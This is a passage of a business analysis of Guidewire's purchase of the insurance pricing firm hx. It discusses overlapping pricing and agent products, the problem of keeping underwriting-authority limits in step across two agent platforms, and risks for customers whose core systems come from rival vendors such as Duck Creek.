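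For an insurer, the most useful result could be a link between prices and claims. hx keeps the facts and assumptions behind each price, while Guidewire's systems hold policies, claims and bills. Suppose an insurer raised its industry factor for certain factories from 1.20 to 1.35 after a run of fires. If the two systems were connected, its actuaries could compare those factories' claims with hx's calculated prices every year. If claims stabilized at a level matching a factor of 1.28, the insurer could lower its prices before it lost good customers to rivals.

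Actuaries can already do this by exporting data from both systems and matching the policies, so the gain is saved time and fewer mismatched records. Because fires are rare, it would still be hard to tell 1.28 from 1.35.

Lagonsin reports that the companies also cited Celent research, which found that AI can improve underwriting efficiency and reduce loss ratios by using data such as satellite images. That supports using AI in underwriting in general, but it doesn't show that hx is worth more as part of Guidewire than as a separate company.

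### Overlapping products

Guidewire already has its own PricingCenter and UnderwritingCenter. At its customer conference in autumn 2025, it launched new pricing and underwriting products with AI-powered automation (Guidewire, 2025), a year before it agreed to buy hx. Its decision to spend $1.7 billion on hx suggests that it may not have been fully satisfied with its own tools for complex commercial risks.

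Guidewire's own agents overlap less with hx's. In August 2026, Guidewire released the Agentic Framework, which insurers can use to build and manage agents that use policy, claims and billing data (Guidewire, 2026). It came with ready-made agents that summarise claims, take the first report of a loss by voice and help underwriters change existing policies. hx's agents mostly work earlier, on submissions and pricing models.

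The two sets could work together on a change during the policy year, such as the manufacturer's extra building in the earlier example. hx could calculate the additional premium, and Guidewire's policy-change agent could help the underwriter amend the contract. That agent was available only to early-access customers when Guidewire announced it.

An insurer that used both hyperoperator and Guidewire's Agentic Framework would have two places to set limits on agents, because each product can run tasks in several steps. If a manager lowered an underwriter's authority from £20 million to £15 million in hx but not in Guidewire's system, a Guidewire agent could still send that underwriter an £18 million case they were no longer allowed to approve. Guidewire would need to connect the two sets of permissions or choose one of them.

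The pricing products raise a similar problem. Guidewire might offer PricingCenter for large numbers of simple policies and hx for complicated ones. An insurer could then price small bakeries in PricingCenter and industrial bakeries in hx, and an actuary raising the fire factor for the baking industry would have to change it in both.

Merging the products would avoid that, but customers might have to move their raters. At the pace hx reported for Allianz Commercial, one tool a week, an insurer with 60 raters would need more than a year to rebuild them. Existing customers should ask Guidewire how long it will support hx's Python models in their present form and which of hx's engineers are staying, since a long support promise is worth less if the people who built the engine leave.

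### Will hx work equally well with rival systems?

Before the sale, hx had no core system of its own to favour. Some of its customers may keep their policies in Duck Creek or another system that competes with Guidewire's, and any that do will soon buy their pricing software from a rival of their core-system supplier.

Guidewire has good reasons not to cut these customers off. Suppose one of them pays hx $2 million a year and would pay Guidewire $5 million a year for a core system. If Guidewire ended hx's connection to the rival system, there might be a 10% chance that the insurer would switch to Guidewire and a 30% chance that it would leave hx. On average, Guidewire would gain $0.5 million a year and lose $0.6 million.

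The calculation changes if Guidewire merely gives new features first to customers who use its own core system. The chance of a switch might fall to 4%, and the chance of losing the insurer to 2%. The expected gain would be $0.2 million, against an expected loss of $0.04 million. Gradual neglect is therefore a bigger concern for customers on rival systems than a sudden cut-off.

The earn-out gives customers some protection. hx's former shareholders receive more if recurring revenue reaches its targets, so any of them still running the company would want to keep every paying customer. That incentive weakens after the last date on which revenue is measured against the targets.

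Confidentiality is another concern. hx stores an insurer's submissions, technical prices and discounts. Its records could also show that the insurer struggles to transfer agreed terms into its Duck Creek system, which would be useful to a Guidewire salesperson. An insurer should ask whether Guidewire's sales staff can see such records, and have the answer written into its contract.

The contract could also commit hx to supporting the existing connection for a fixed period, say five years, and to releasing new features for all core systems on the same day. If hx broke those promises, the insurer should be able to leave early with its data and formulas. A large customer is more likely to get such terms than an MGA with three raters.

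Guidewire doesn't control Duck Creek's side of the connection. Duck Creek now sells its own underwriting workbench and may prefer that its customers use it. It could delay changes that hx needs, even if Guidewire keeps its promises.
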